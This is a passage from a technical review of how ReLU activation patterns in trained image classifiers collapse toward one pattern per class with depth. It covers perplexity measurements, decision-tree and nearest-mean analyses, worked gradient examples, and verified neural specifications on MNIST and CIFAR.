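At layer 2, the entropy is ½ ln 2 + ¼ ln 4 + ⅛ ln 8 + ⅛ ln 8 = 1.21, so the perplexity is $e^{1.21}$, or about 3.4. This is lower than the number of distinct patterns, which is four, because half the images share one pattern.

Rare patterns have little effect on perplexity. If 990 of a class's 1,000 images share a pattern and the other ten each have their own, the class has 11 patterns but a perplexity of only 1.08. Each class's perplexity also depends only on that class's images, so it cannot show whether two classes share a pattern. A layer whose units were all off for every image would have a perplexity of 1 for every class, even though its single pattern could not distinguish the classes.

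### Where the number of patterns falls

Davel and colleagues trained MLPs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In one set of networks they varied the depth up to ten hidden layers, with 100 units per layer, and in another they varied the width at a depth of ten. They trained each network from three random starting points, kept the version with the lowest error on held-out validation images, and measured perplexity on the test images, about 1,000 per class.

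In networks that were deep and wide enough, perplexity was almost 1,000 in the first two layers and very near 1 in the later ones. The drop between them was sharper in wider networks and more gradual on Fashion-MNIST. It occurred at about the same layer regardless of the network's depth, so deeper networks had more layers after the drop. These extra layers did not affect accuracy, even in networks with 20 hidden layers.

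Narrow networks had lower perplexity in their first layers, although even 20 units can form over a million on/off patterns.

Mouton and Davel (2022), in *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs*, repeated the experiment with exact counts. They trained their networks until the networks classified every training image correctly, then counted the patterns of all 55,000 training images. They also trained a decision tree on each layer's patterns. The tree classifies an image by checking whether particular units are on, one at a time. The table gives averages over three MNIST networks with ten hidden layers of 100 units.

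| Layer | Distinct patterns | Patterns with at least 1,000 images | Questions in the tree | Tree's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 0 | 4,682 | 89.6% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 0 | 1,341 | 95.7% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 0 | 184 | 97.5% |
| 4 | 5,236 | 10 | 33 | 97.8% |
| 5 | 900 | 14 | 14 | 97.9% |
| 6 | 342 | 17 | 10 | 97.8% |
| 7 | 161 | 13 | 9 | 97.9% |
| 8 | 138 | 17 | 9 | 97.9% |
| 9 | 187 | 13 | 9 | 97.8% |
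| 10 | 196 | 15 | 9 | 97.8% |

"One pattern per class" is therefore an approximation. The last layer still had 196 patterns, or about 20 per class, but most images had one of a few common patterns. Fifteen patterns had at least 1,000 images each, and a tree built from only those 15 correctly classified 98.0% of the training images and 95.8% of the test images.

No two classes shared a pattern at any layer of the MNIST networks with 100 units per layer. In the Fashion-MNIST networks of the same width, classes shared a few patterns in the first layer and almost none from the third layer on. Sharing was much more common in narrow networks, often because an image looked unlike the rest of its class. For example, in the fifth layer of an MNIST network with 20 units per layer, four unusual 5s had the same pattern as 3,221 of the 3s.

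### Early compression without early sorting

Davel and colleagues conclude that these networks compress their class discrimination into the early layers. They also describe the first layers as general "sample differentiators", which don't have to sort images by class. The counts support both statements, though the two may seem to conflict.

In the ten-layer MNIST networks, the first two layers gave nearly every image its own pattern. The number of patterns then fell from 52,265 at layer 2 to 900 at layer 5, so most of the merging took place in the first half of the network.

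The decision trees show how a layer can contain class information without sorting images by class. A tree using the first layer's on/off states classified 89.6% of the test images correctly, but it needed 4,682 yes-or-no questions, so it reused many of the 100 units. By layer 7, a tree needed only nine questions, the minimum for separating ten classes. The first layer's patterns already carried most of the information about the class, and the next few layers put it into a form that very few units can express.

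### Which images train a unit

Davel and colleagues trace this behaviour to the rule that adjusts the weights during training. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the network's error. Consider the weight $w_{jk}$ that connects unit $k$ in one layer to unit $j$ in the next. For one image, we can follow the effect of a small change in this weight through to the output:

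1. The change alters the weighted sum $z_j$ in proportion to $h_k$, the activation of unit $k$. If unit $k$ is off, nothing happens.
2. The ReLU passes the change on only if unit $j$ is on.
3. The change then travels along every path from unit $j$ to an output unit. Each weight on the path multiplies it, and a single unit that is off blocks the whole path.
4. At the output, the change matters in proportion to the remaining error, which is the target $y_c$ minus the output $f_c$. The target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

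Multiplying these factors and adding up the results for all images $s$ gives the update

$$\Delta w_{jk} = \eta \sum_{s} h_k^{s}\; T(z_j^{s}) \sum_{p} \Big(\prod_{w \in p} w\Big)\big(y_{c(p)}^{s} - f_{c(p)}^{s}\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and $T$ is 1 for a positive sum and 0 otherwise. The second sum covers the paths $p$ that are open for image $s$, and $c(p)$ is the class at the end of the path. The formula assumes squared error and an output layer without softmax. With softmax and cross-entropy, it has the same form, and $f_c$ is the predicted probability.

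An image affects a unit's incoming weights only if it activates that unit. Images that the network already classifies with little error have little influence, even if they activate the unit strongly. In effect, each unit has its own training set, which changes as the weights change.

### One update with numbers

Suppose unit $j$ in the last hidden layer has no bias and receives input from two units with weights 0.6 and −0.4. It connects to the output unit for class A with a weight of 0.5, and we ignore the other outputs for simplicity. The learning rate is 0.1, so each image's contribution to the change in an incoming weight is its error times its input on that weight times 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The errors below also depend on other hidden units, so they can't be calculated from this unit alone.

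| Image | Class | Inputs | Error | Weighted sum before | Weighted sum after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (2, 0) | +0.8 | 1.2 | 1.26 |
| 2 | A | (2, 1) | +0.1 | 0.8 | 0.805 |
| 3 | B | (2, 2) | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 4 | B | (1, 3) | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.735 |

Image 4 has a large error but does not activate the unit, so it contributes nothing. The other three images change the weights by

$$\Delta w_1 = 0.05\,(0.8 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 2 - 0.6 \times 2) = 0.03$$

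$$\Delta w_2 = 0.05\,(0.8 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 1 - 0.6 \times 2) = -0.055$$

The new weights are 0.63 and −0.455. Image 1 has no effect on the second weight because its second input is 0, and image 2 has little effect on either weight because its error is small.

After the update, the weighted sum is higher for both images of class A and lower for both images of class B. If the errors stayed the same, eight such updates would lower the sum for image 3 to 0 and switch the unit off for that image. The unit would then be on for both images of class A and neither image of class B, so only the class A images would continue to train it. If the unit's weight to the output had been negative, the same rule would have pushed the unit toward class B.

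Davel and colleagues describe this as two interacting systems. In the discrete system, the on/off states determine which images train which unit. In the continuous system, the sizes of the activations and errors determine how far the weights move, and these weight changes may switch units on or off for some images.

The derivation shows how a unit can become specific to a class, but it does not prove that all images of a class must end up with the same pattern. It also applies to every layer, including the first two, where images of the same class still have different patterns. One likely reason for the difference between layers is that a first-layer unit can only divide images with a flat boundary in pixel space, and images of the same class often lie on both sides of it. Later layers receive activations that earlier layers have already rearranged. Davel and colleagues trained their networks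 with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, so the formula does not give the exact steps those networks took.

### Classifying from on/off states or from activation values

To measure how much each system contributes, Davel and colleagues built three classifiers for every layer. The first uses only on/off states. For each unit, it records the share of training images in each class that activate the unit. If a unit is on for 90% of the 4s and 20% of the 9s, then finding it on multiplies the odds of a 4 over a 9 by 4.5, and finding it off divides them by 8. The classifier multiplies this evidence across all units in the layer, accounts for how common each class is, and chooses the most probable class.

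The second classifier does the same with continuous values. For each class, it estimates the distribution of each unit's weighted sum before the ReLU. The third uses the on/off estimate when a sum is negative and the continuous estimate otherwise. All three treat the units as independent, which they are not, so their accuracy is only a rough measure of how much information about class a layer's activations contain.

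In a Fashion-MNIST network with six hidden layers of 100 units, the combined classifier was more accurate than the other two at the first layer. The differences shrank with depth, and in the later layers all three had practically the same accuracy, about equal to or slightly better than the network's own. Once units are on for nearly all images of a class or for none, knowing how active they are adds little.

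In the first epoch (the first pass through the training images), the continuous classifier initially did worse than the on/off classifier, but it caught up as training stabilised. Over later epochs, accuracy improved visibly in the deeper layers and much less in the early ones.

The three classifiers reached the same accuracy only in networks with enough layers, and they did so at an earlier layer on MNIST than on Fashion-MNIST. In narrow networks, accuracy was poor in the early layers, especially when the classifier used only on/off states. Wider layers generally helped, but in the first layers the continuous classifier seemed to become less accurate as width increased.

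The pattern does not depend on the ReLU's sharp corner. Davel and colleagues repeated the experiment on Fashion-MNIST with sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. They counted a unit as on if its output exceeded 0.5. The on/off classifier again worked well, though the continuous one was slightly better in deeper layers. With ReLU units, changes that add noise to training, such as batch normalisation, generally raised layer perplexity and made units less all-or-nothing.

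### The order of events during training

*Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) found that nearly every MNIST image had its own pattern in untrained networks with a single hidden layer. Simple classifiers that used these patterns did poorly before training and improved with it. The first layer can therefore give nearly every image its own pattern without training, and training helps by changing which images have similar patterns.

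He and colleagues also followed five-layer MLPs with 40 units per layer as they trained on CIFAR-10. To measure how often images share patterns, they used the redundancy ratio

$$\frac{n-m}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of images and $m$ the number of different patterns. At the first layer the ratio was almost always 0, and the patterns were poor predictors of class. In higher layers, more images shared patterns and the predictions were better. These differences between layers agree with what Davel and colleagues found in other networks.

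The move from one pattern per image to one per class happens with depth in a trained network, but the number of patterns at a given layer need not fall from epoch to epoch. For patterns that covered the whole network, the redundancy ratio fell during training, so the images came to have a larger number of distinct patterns, even as the patterns became better predictors of class. He and colleagues report a similar effect of training time on single layers. One possible explanation is that random weights in the higher layers had given the same pattern to images from different classes, and training had to separate them.

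In *Nonlinear reconfiguration of network edges, topology and information content*, Shine, Li and colleagues (2021) projected the activity of a network onto three dimensions while it learned to classify MNIST digits. During the first 10 epochs, the digit classes overlapped and their means were close together. From epoch 11 to epoch 300, the classes spread out, and after that the distances between images of the same class fell sharply. The highest training accuracy coincided with increases in distance both within and between classes, so the network could fit its training images without compact classes. However, three dimensions leave out much of the variation, and the result comes from a single training run.

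*ReLU Code Space* (2020) compares two training procedures that reached indistinguishable final accuracies, although the number of distinct patterns among the training images changed quite differently over the epochs. The paper also examines an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input instead of predicting labels. The patterns of different classes did not form well-separated clusters in its higher layers, and this became more pronounced as training progressed, so depth alone evidently does not produce class-specific patterns.

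On/off patterns may never settle completely. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) describes a two-layer network that learned to distinguish 3s from 5s by gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. Even late in training, some units kept switching on and off for the same images. If the output weights and every image's pattern stay fixed, training the hidden weights amounts to logistic regression. Each switch changes the features the regression uses. The discrete patterns and continuous weights therefore affect each other in this network, but it has only one hidden layer, so it cannot show how switching varies with depth.

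### Theory of compression from layer to layer

The most precise theory of layerwise compression concerns distances instead of on/off states. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* proves that within-class variability decays geometrically from layer to layer in linear networks. The proof requires suitable starting weights and assumes gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

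*Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) separately analyses how within-class and between-class variability change across layers. For each, the proof compares the part along the directions that the first layer's weights amplify most with the part along the remaining directions. It also shows that, under its conditions, the main directions in one layer's output nearly match those that the next layer's weights amplify most. This alignment allows compression to accumulate. Without it, a layer could enlarge differences that the previous layer had reduced.

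The alignment and the geometric decay do not directly explain why images come to share on/off patterns, because a linear network has no on/off states. But the theory does suggest why the number of patterns might fall abruptly even if distances shrink steadily.

Suppose that a class's weighted sums at each unit are normally distributed, with a mean on one side of zero. An image has the usual on/off state at that unit unless its sum falls on the other side. To have the usual pattern for the whole layer, it must have the usual state at every unit. Now suppose that the layers have 100 independent units each, and that the spread of the sums, relative to the distance of their mean from zero, shrinks by a third from one layer to the next:

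| Layer | Distance of mean from zero ÷ spread | Images with the unusual state at a given unit | Images with the usual pattern at all 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 16% | almost none |
| Second | 1.5 | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Third | 2.25 | 1.2% | 29% |
| Fourth | 3.38 | 0.04% | 96% |

The spread shrinks by the same proportion each time, but the share of images with the usual pattern jumps from 0.1% to 96% in two layers. These percentages are only an illustration, because real units are not independent and their sums need not follow a normal distribution. Still, they show that a steady improvement like the one He and Su found in their batch-normalised networks could produce a sharp drop in perplexity, without any one layer doing something special.

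### Similar patterns in wide networks

More recent experiments test whether images of the same class have similar patterns, even if not identical ones. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) record whether each unit's output is positive or negative. For ReLU units, this is the same as the on/off pattern if zeros count as negative, but the definition also works for smoother activation functions whose outputs can be negative.

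In one study, researchers trained 540 sufficiently large networks, including MLPs, residual networks and vision transformers, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then classified each test image by a vote among the training images whose on/off patterns in the last hidden layer differed from its own at the fewest units. The vote was about as accurate as the networks, although it did not use the sizes of the activations.

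On CIFAR-10, Göring and colleagues trained MLPs with 1 to 12 hidden layers and 4 to 4,096 units per layer. The vote's error came within three percentage points of the network's own only when the network was both deep and wide enough. This agrees with the depth and width thresholds that Davel and colleagues found on easier images.

Part of the explanation is that in a wide layer, the signs of the activations can matter more to the output than their exact sizes. Göring and colleagues split each output score into two parts. The first replaces each unit's activation with its average over the images where that unit has the same sign, so it depends only on the signs. The second contains the deviations from those averages. If the units favour the correct class on average, the correct class's lead in the first part grows in proportion to the number of units $d$. The deviations partly cancel, so their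 total grows at most as $\sqrt{d}$. For example, suppose each unit adds 0.1 to the lead and has an independent deviation of about 0.5. With 100 units, the lead is 10 and the combined deviation is about 5. With 1,600 units, the lead is 160 and the combined deviation is about 20.

Depth matters because the units must first favour the correct class. In networks with one hidden layer they hardly did, and extra width could not make up for it.

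Images in a class can have similar on/off patterns before neural collapse makes the class compact, because two images may activate the same units to very different degrees. In the MLPs that Göring and colleagues trained on SVHN, most configurations had more variability within classes than between them. The nearest-class-mean rule reached at most about 70% accuracy, compared with about 80% for the full networks.

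To test whether similar patterns help a network classify new images, Göring and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever two images of the same class had overlapping patterns. They trained an eight-layer MLP this way on SVHN, with 1,024 units per layer and a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. Training accuracy still reached 97%, but test accuracy fell to about 40%. The results were similar for ReLU units, while networks with tanh units, whose outputs range from −1 to 1, were less affected.

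The network could memorise its training images without giving images of the same class similar patterns, but it did much worse on new images. This is stronger evidence than the correlation Göring and colleagues also found between pattern similarity and accuracy. The penalty may also have disturbed other properties of the network, so the drop in accuracy may not be due to the patterns alone.

### Layers that still need activation values

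How well on/off states can replace activation values depends on the layer. In *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2024) report work from 2020 on networks with five convolutional layers. They replaced all positive activations in one layer with a single constant, left the zeros unchanged, and measured accuracy without retraining. On MNIST, the network kept most of its accuracy at the first and last convolutional layers. On CIFAR-10, accuracy also stayed close to the original at the last convolutional layer. On both datasets, accuracy was lower at the middle layers.

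The on/off states of the middle layers may still have contained enough class information. The later weights were trained on the original activations, so changing their input could reduce accuracy even if a newly trained classifier would have done well on the new input. Jung and colleagues therefore treat their accuracies as a lower bound on the information in the on/off states.

### The most probable patterns in a small network

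Researchers can also calculate the common patterns of a class from the weights instead of counting them. Chaudhari and Moura (2025), in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, did this for an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 16 units. They modelled the pixels of each class as a multivariate normal distribution and calculated how likely each unit was to be on. Layer by layer, they fixed the state of any unit that was very likely to be on or very likely to be off, and let the others take both states. This produced a set of probable patterns for each class.

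With a loose criterion, they fixed a unit as on if its probability of being on was above 0.6 and as off if it was below 0.4. The resulting sets contained the patterns of only 1% to 16% of test images, depending on the digit. With a strict criterion of 0.9 and 0.1, the sets were larger and contained the patterns of 63% to 100% of test images. The share was lowest for 2s and at or near 100% for 0s, 3s, 5s and 7s.

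These figures are compatible with a perplexity near 1 in later layers. Chaudhari and Moura count a pattern across all three hidden layers together, so a difference at a single first-layer unit gives two images different patterns. Their network is also shallow and narrow, and the normal distribution is a simplified model of how handwritten digits vary. A class can also have many patterns despite high coverage. With ten undecided units, the first layer alone would have 1,024 possible patterns.

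## The idea of a typical activation pattern for each class

In the later layers of the larger MLPs that Davel and colleagues trained, most images of a digit had the same on/off pattern. One interpretation is that such a network has a typical pattern for each digit, called a class archetype, and recognises a new image by comparing it with the ten archetypes. This interpretation combines three claims that need different evidence.

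The weakest claim is that each class has an average activation pattern. This is true of any data, because every set of activation vectors has a mean, even if the labels are random. But the mean may not resemble the activations of any image in the class. At layer 1 of the four-point network, the images of class A have the activations (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0), so their mean is (1, 1, 0, 0). No input can produce this vector, because the first two units compute ReLU($x+y$) and ReLU($-x-y$), which are never both above zero. An experimenter can test whether the mean describes the class by measuring how far the images' activations spread around it.

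To test the claim that closeness to a class's pattern predicts the network's answer, an experimenter can apply the nearest-class-mean rule to new images and compare its choices with the network's answers instead of the correct labels. Overall agreement can be misleading because accuracy alone can make it high. If the network and the rule are each correct on 97% of the images, they must agree on at least 94%. The images that the network misclassifies are more informative, since the rule should choose the same wrong class if the claim is true.

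The matching claim is that the network classifies an image by comparing its activations with each class's typical pattern. Accurately predicting the network's answers from these patterns cannot establish this, because any measure that separates the classes well will predict an accurate network's answers, whether or not the network computes that measure. If the claim is true, moving the activations from one class's pattern toward another's should change the answer, while equally large changes that leave the distances to the patterns unchanged should not. Ablation experiments, which switch off or replace units, can test this.

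At the last hidden layer, matching can be the same thing as ordinary linear classification. The squared distance between an activation vector $h$ and a class mean $\mu_c$ is

$$\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - 2\,\mu_c\cdot h + \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest mean is the one with the highest value of $\mu_c\cdot h - \tfrac12\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$. An output unit computes $w_c\cdot h + b_c$. If each unit's weights equal its class mean and its bias equals $-\tfrac12\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$, the output layer performs this comparison exactly. Papyan, Han and Donoho report that in neural collapse, the output weights also come to line up with the class means, measured from the overall mean. It is then fair to describe the network's last step as matching, but this doesn't mean that any earlier layer compares its input with a class pattern.

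### Other meanings of "archetype"

Several papers use "archetype" to mean something other than a class mean. In archetypal analysis, archetypes are extreme points, and every other point is a mixture of them.

*Finding Archetypal Spaces Using Neural Networks* (2019) trains an autoencoder whose inner layer expresses each data point as a mixture of extremes. For the inputs of the four-point network, these extremes would be the corners of the square, whereas both class means lie at its centre.

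*Explaining Latent Representations of Neural Networks with Archetypal Analysis* (Wedenborg, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2026) applies archetypal analysis layer by layer to trained convolutional networks and vision transformers. It reports that the archetypes are robust and do not depend on the dataset. The method does not use labels, so an archetype need not correspond to a class. A typical image may also lie far from every archetype.

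*Generating Neural Archetypes to Instruct Fast and Interpretable Decisions* uses "archetype" for the centre of a cluster, and trains a classifier on these centres. This is closer to a class mean, but a class can have several clusters.

### Averaged activation profiles

Some researchers use class averages to compare classes, without claiming that they explain individual answers. Krug (2024), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a method from brain research. Neuroscientists repeat a stimulus many times, record the brain's electrical activity and average the recordings, which removes activity unrelated to the stimulus. Krug averages a layer's activations over all images of a group, such as a class, and then subtracts the overall average:

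$$\text{profile}_c = \mu_c - \mu_G$$

If the overall mean is not subtracted, units that are highly active for every class can hide less active units that distinguish the classes. At layer 1 of the four-point network, the overall mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so the profile of class A is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Each value measures how much more or less active a unit is for class A than on average, not the activation itself.

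The overall mean can be misleading when one class is much larger than the others. If 90% of the images belonged to class A and the rest to class B, the overall mean would be close to A's mean, so A's profile would contain only a tenth of the difference between the two class means and B's would contain nine-tenths. Krug's alternative is to subtract the average of the class means, which gives every class equal weight.

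Krug points out a limit to the comparison with brain recordings. An experimenter can read a network's activations exactly, so there is no measurement noise to remove. Averaging instead removes differences between images of the same class, and the network may use those differences.

An average also doesn't show whether two units are active for the same images. *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (2021) partly addresses this by linking the units with the highest average activation for each class in a graph, where link strength reflects how often two units are active together. For class A in the four-point network, units 1 and 2 have equally high averages, but the link between them would have a strength of zero.

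### How well class means predict the answers

The nearest-class-mean rule is the most direct test of the prediction claim, and how well it matches a network's answers depends on the network and the images. It reproduced all the answers of Parker and colleagues' MNIST and SVHN networks, but only on training images and after very long training. In Göring and colleagues' SVHN networks, the rule was at least about ten percentage points less accurate than the full networks, so the two disagreed on at least about a tenth of the images.

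Göring and colleagues' vote among similar on/off patterns did better, but it compares each new image with the whole training set rather than with a typical pattern for each class. Mouton and Davel's decision tree comes closer to using one pattern per class, since it was built from only 15 common patterns for the ten digits.

### A map of all layers at once

In *Coloring the Black Box*, Pardo, Gutiérrez-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2019) looked for class patterns across a whole network. They trained an MLP with 12 hidden layers of 200 units each on MNIST, and it classified 96.57% of the test digits correctly. Its units resemble ReLU units but can have small negative outputs.

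For each image, Pardo and colleagues joined the activations of all 12 layers into a list of 2,400 numbers. They then trained an autoencoder to compress each list to two numbers and reconstruct the list from them. The two numbers give each image a position on a plane. Unlike t-SNE, the trained autoencoder can place new images on an existing map.

The digits formed clusters on the map, and misclassified digits tended to lie between them. Pardo and colleagues trained another small network to estimate the classification error from an image's position, and its estimates were high in the same areas. One 4 that the classifier mistook for a 2 had weak activations and lay between the clusters for those two digits. A 6 that it mistook for a 4 activated units associated with both digits.

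These observations fit the prediction claim, although the evidence is mainly visual. When Pardo and colleagues added increasing noise to an image of a 1, it moved away from the original on the map, and the network tended to mistake it for a 2 or a 4. But noise in the image affects every layer, so the experiment cannot show whether the network's answer depends on closeness to a class pattern.

To get a typical pattern for each digit, the researchers averaged the digit's positions on the map and used the autoencoder to reconstruct the 2,400 activations at that point. They chose this method because, they say, integrating over all possible activations would take too much computation. However, a plain average over the images would take little computation, and the reconstruction can differ from it because the autoencoder is not linear. If a digit formed two clusters, its average position could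 even fall in the gap between them.

Pardo and colleagues then assigned each unit to the digit for which its reconstructed activation was highest, and sorted the units in each layer by digit. In the plots, each digit had a bright stripe of active units running through the network. They took this as evidence that each class has a common activation pattern.

### Why sorted units form stripes

Sorting units by their preferred class tends to produce stripes even when there is no pattern. Suppose each unit's average activations for the ten digits are ten independent random numbers from the same normal distribution. On average, the largest will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the other nine about 0.17 below it. After sorting, each digit therefore has a bright stripe about a tenth of the layer wide. Pardo and colleagues found that roughly equal numbers of units preferred each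 digit, but random numbers would give the same result.

The height of the stripes can still be informative. If the labels were random and each class had 6,000 images, a stripe in the class averages would stand out by only about 2% of a unit's spread across individual images. Even this could be visible on a colour scale stretched to fit the data. A fairer test would use half the images to find each unit's preferred digit and the other half to draw the plot. Pardo and colleagues' plots of individual digits are better evidence than the averages, because sorting based on noise would rarely produce a clear stripe for a single new image.

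Joining the layers also hides where grouping begins. If the last eight layers grouped the digits perfectly and the first four not at all, the map could still have ten tight clusters. The sorted plots draw each layer separately, but the autoencoder reconstructs all the layers from the same two numbers. Its reconstruction of the first layer is therefore close to an average over images with similar positions on the map, and does not show how much those images differ at that layer. Encoding each layer separately would avoid this.

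### Class patterns made of on/off states

A typical pattern need not be an average. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, define one as a list of units that should be on and a list of units that should be off, and they ignore all other units. To find the lists for class $c$, they count how many of its $N_c$ training images activate each unit $k$. If this number is $n_k$, the lists are

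$$\text{on} = \{k : n_k/N_c \ge \delta\}, \qquad \text{off} = \{k : n_k/N_c \le 1-\delta\}$$

where $\delta$ is a threshold above 0.5. An image follows the pattern if every listed unit is in its listed state. With $\delta = 1$, the lists contain only units that have the same state for all training images of the class. A lower threshold adds units to the lists, so fewer images follow the pattern.

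At layer 1 of the four-point network, units 1 and 2 are each on for one image of class A and off for the other, so neither is part of the class's typical pattern. Units 3 and 4 are off for both images. The typical pattern for class A is therefore "units 3 and 4 off", which fits all of class A and none of class B. Layer perplexity is 2 because the two images of class A have different full on/off patterns, even though they share this shorter one.

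Even so, the pattern does not describe how the network classifies other inputs. Units 3 and 4 are both off only if $x$ and $y$ are exactly equal. The input (0.9, 1.1) turns unit 4 on, which breaks the pattern. But layer 2 converts this input to (2, 0.2), and an output layer that picks the more active unit still outputs A. The input (0, 0) turns every unit off, so it matches the patterns of both classes.

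On MNIST, Geng and colleagues used networks with 256 units per layer and mined the patterns across all layers. Adding up their counts for the ten digits gives the following totals for the 10,000 test images:

| Threshold $\delta$ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
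| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.99, the share of images that followed their own digit's pattern ranged from 71% for 8s to 84% for 1s. The 84% that the paper's abstract gives for MNIST is the figure for the digit 1 alone. An image that follows a class's pattern almost always belongs to that class, but some images in the class do not follow it.

### What verification proves

Counting test images cannot rule out that an unseen image follows the pattern for 1 but gets a different answer. Geng and colleagues therefore used Marabou, a program that checks mathematical statements about neural networks, to determine whether any possible input follows the pattern for class $i$ but makes the network score some other class at least as high as $i$. If no such input exists, every input that follows the pattern gets the answer $i$, including inputs that look nothing like digits.

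The pattern makes this check easier by fixing whether each listed unit outputs 0 or passes on its weighted sum unchanged, so Marabou doesn't need to consider both cases. If the pattern fixed every unit, the network would reduce to one linear formula. Each remaining unit can double the number of cases, so 20 of them can produce more than a million combinations.

For the digit 1 and a threshold of 0.99, Marabou proved that no input following the pattern could be classified as any other digit. Verification usually covers much less, proving only that the answer for a particular image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The largest $\varepsilon$ in the competition from which Geng and colleagues took their networks was 0.05. Any two MNIST images of the same digit differ by more than that in at least one pixel, so such a proof for a training image does not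 cover the test images.

Geng and colleagues also combined the two conditions. They took seven MNIST images for which small pixel changes were known to cause errors. For six of them, they proved that the answer stayed the same for all altered images that still followed the 0.99 pattern, even with $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

Geng and colleagues also checked whether one input can follow the patterns of two digits, as (0, 0) does in the four-point network. They constructed such an input for every pair of digits at a threshold of 1, and proved that none exists at 0.99.

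The results were weaker for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. No pattern existed at a threshold of 1. With a threshold of 0.9 and $\varepsilon = 0.12$, they verified three of seven images, and they checked each image against only one wrong class.

These proofs support the prediction claim in one direction, because every image that follows the pattern gets the predicted answer, but the network can give the same answer for images that don't. The proofs do not establish the matching claim, because a condition can guarantee an answer without being what the network computes. In the four-point network, for example, the output depends on which layer 2 unit is more active, and no step checks whether units 3 and 4 are off.

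### Minimal patterns

Many units in these patterns are unnecessary for the proof. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) start with the full pattern and remove one unit at a time, putting a unit back if the proof fails without it. Each removal can only increase the number of inputs that follow the pattern.

They tested this on an MNIST network with four layers of 256 units and a threshold of 0.99:

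| Digit | Units in full pattern | Test images covered | Units in minimal pattern | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 71.5% | 480 | 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 | 70.1% | 491 | 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 | 75.2% | 506 | 97.5% |

The full pattern for 1 covered 70.1% of the test images, versus 84% in the earlier paper at the same threshold, so coverage figures are best compared within a single paper.

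Surprisingly many images follow the full patterns, given how many units each pattern includes. If each of the 751 units for the digit 0 had the unusual state for 1% of images, independently of the others, only about 0.05% of images would follow the whole pattern. Therefore, many units must have the unusual state less often than the threshold allows, or the unusual states must tend to occur in the same images.

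A pattern is minimal if removing any unit from it would break the proof. There may be several minimal patterns, and some may be longer than others. Suppose we number the two units in layer 2 of the four-point network 5 and 6. The full pattern for class A is then "3 off, 4 off, 5 on, 6 off". If we try to remove units 3 and 4 first, we end up with "5 on, 6 off", but if we try unit 6 first, we end up with "3 off, 4 off, 5 on". Both patterns guarantee the answer A, and both are minimal. The 480 units for the digit 0 are therefore enough for a proof, but they are not necessarily the units the network uses to recognise a 0.

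Removing units one by one required 751 calls to Marabou for the digit 0. A faster method, which removes random groups of units, needed 33 calls and left 532 units, and the resulting pattern covered 93.0% of the test images. Another method estimates which units to keep by using images altered to fool the network. It needed 15 calls and left 618 units, and its pattern covered 81.3% of the test images.

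Verification is not yet possible for a network as large as VGG-19, so Geng and colleagues could only estimate patterns for its fully connected layers. On average, each pattern covered about 40% of its class's training images. None of the altered images that fooled the network followed the original class's pattern. This result is encouraging but not a proof. A pattern that excludes more than half of a class's ordinary images would probably exclude many altered ones too.

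More recent work replaces the single pattern with a set of allowed ones. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026) records the on/off states of a classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units. The patterns that images of a class produce form its allowed set, and algebraic rules describe the forbidden combinations. For class A at layer 1 of the four-point network, the rules would be that units 3 and 4 are never on and that units 1 and 2 are never on together. Neither the class mean nor Geng and colleagues' lists can express the last rule. However, a combination's absence does not prove that the class can never produce it, because the training set may contain too few images.

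### Predicting answers from stored patterns

Lee (2019), in *Library network, a possible path to explainable neural networks*, tested the prediction claim with individual stored patterns instead of averages. For each layer, his method goes through the training images and compares each activation vector $h$ with every stored vector $s$ by their cosine similarity:

$$\frac{h\cdot s}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert s\rVert}$$

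Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. If the highest similarity is below a chosen threshold, the method adds the new vector to the library.

Each stored vector then gets a score for every class, based on the network's outputs for similar training images. An image with similarity $q$ has a weight of $\exp(-(1-q)/0.01)$, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0.37 for a similarity of 0.99 and 0.007 for 0.95. To predict the network's output for a new image, Lee combines the scores of the three most similar stored vectors for an MNIST network and the eight most similar for a CIFAR-10 network.

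Lee used the network's answers instead of the correct labels because testing the prediction claim requires them. He reports that the libraries reliably predicted the answers of a small convolutional network on MNIST test images. Predictions were better in later layers, where the activations were also more alike, so a given threshold produced smaller libraries. The predictions were less accurate for ResNet44, a 44-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10.

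If one pattern per class were enough, a library for ten classes would need only ten vectors. Lee describes this as an extreme case that may not hold in real networks. His MNIST predictions improved with higher thresholds, which produce larger libraries. This result supports the idea that similar activations lead to similar answers, but it fits a nearest-neighbour rule better than a single typical pattern for each class.

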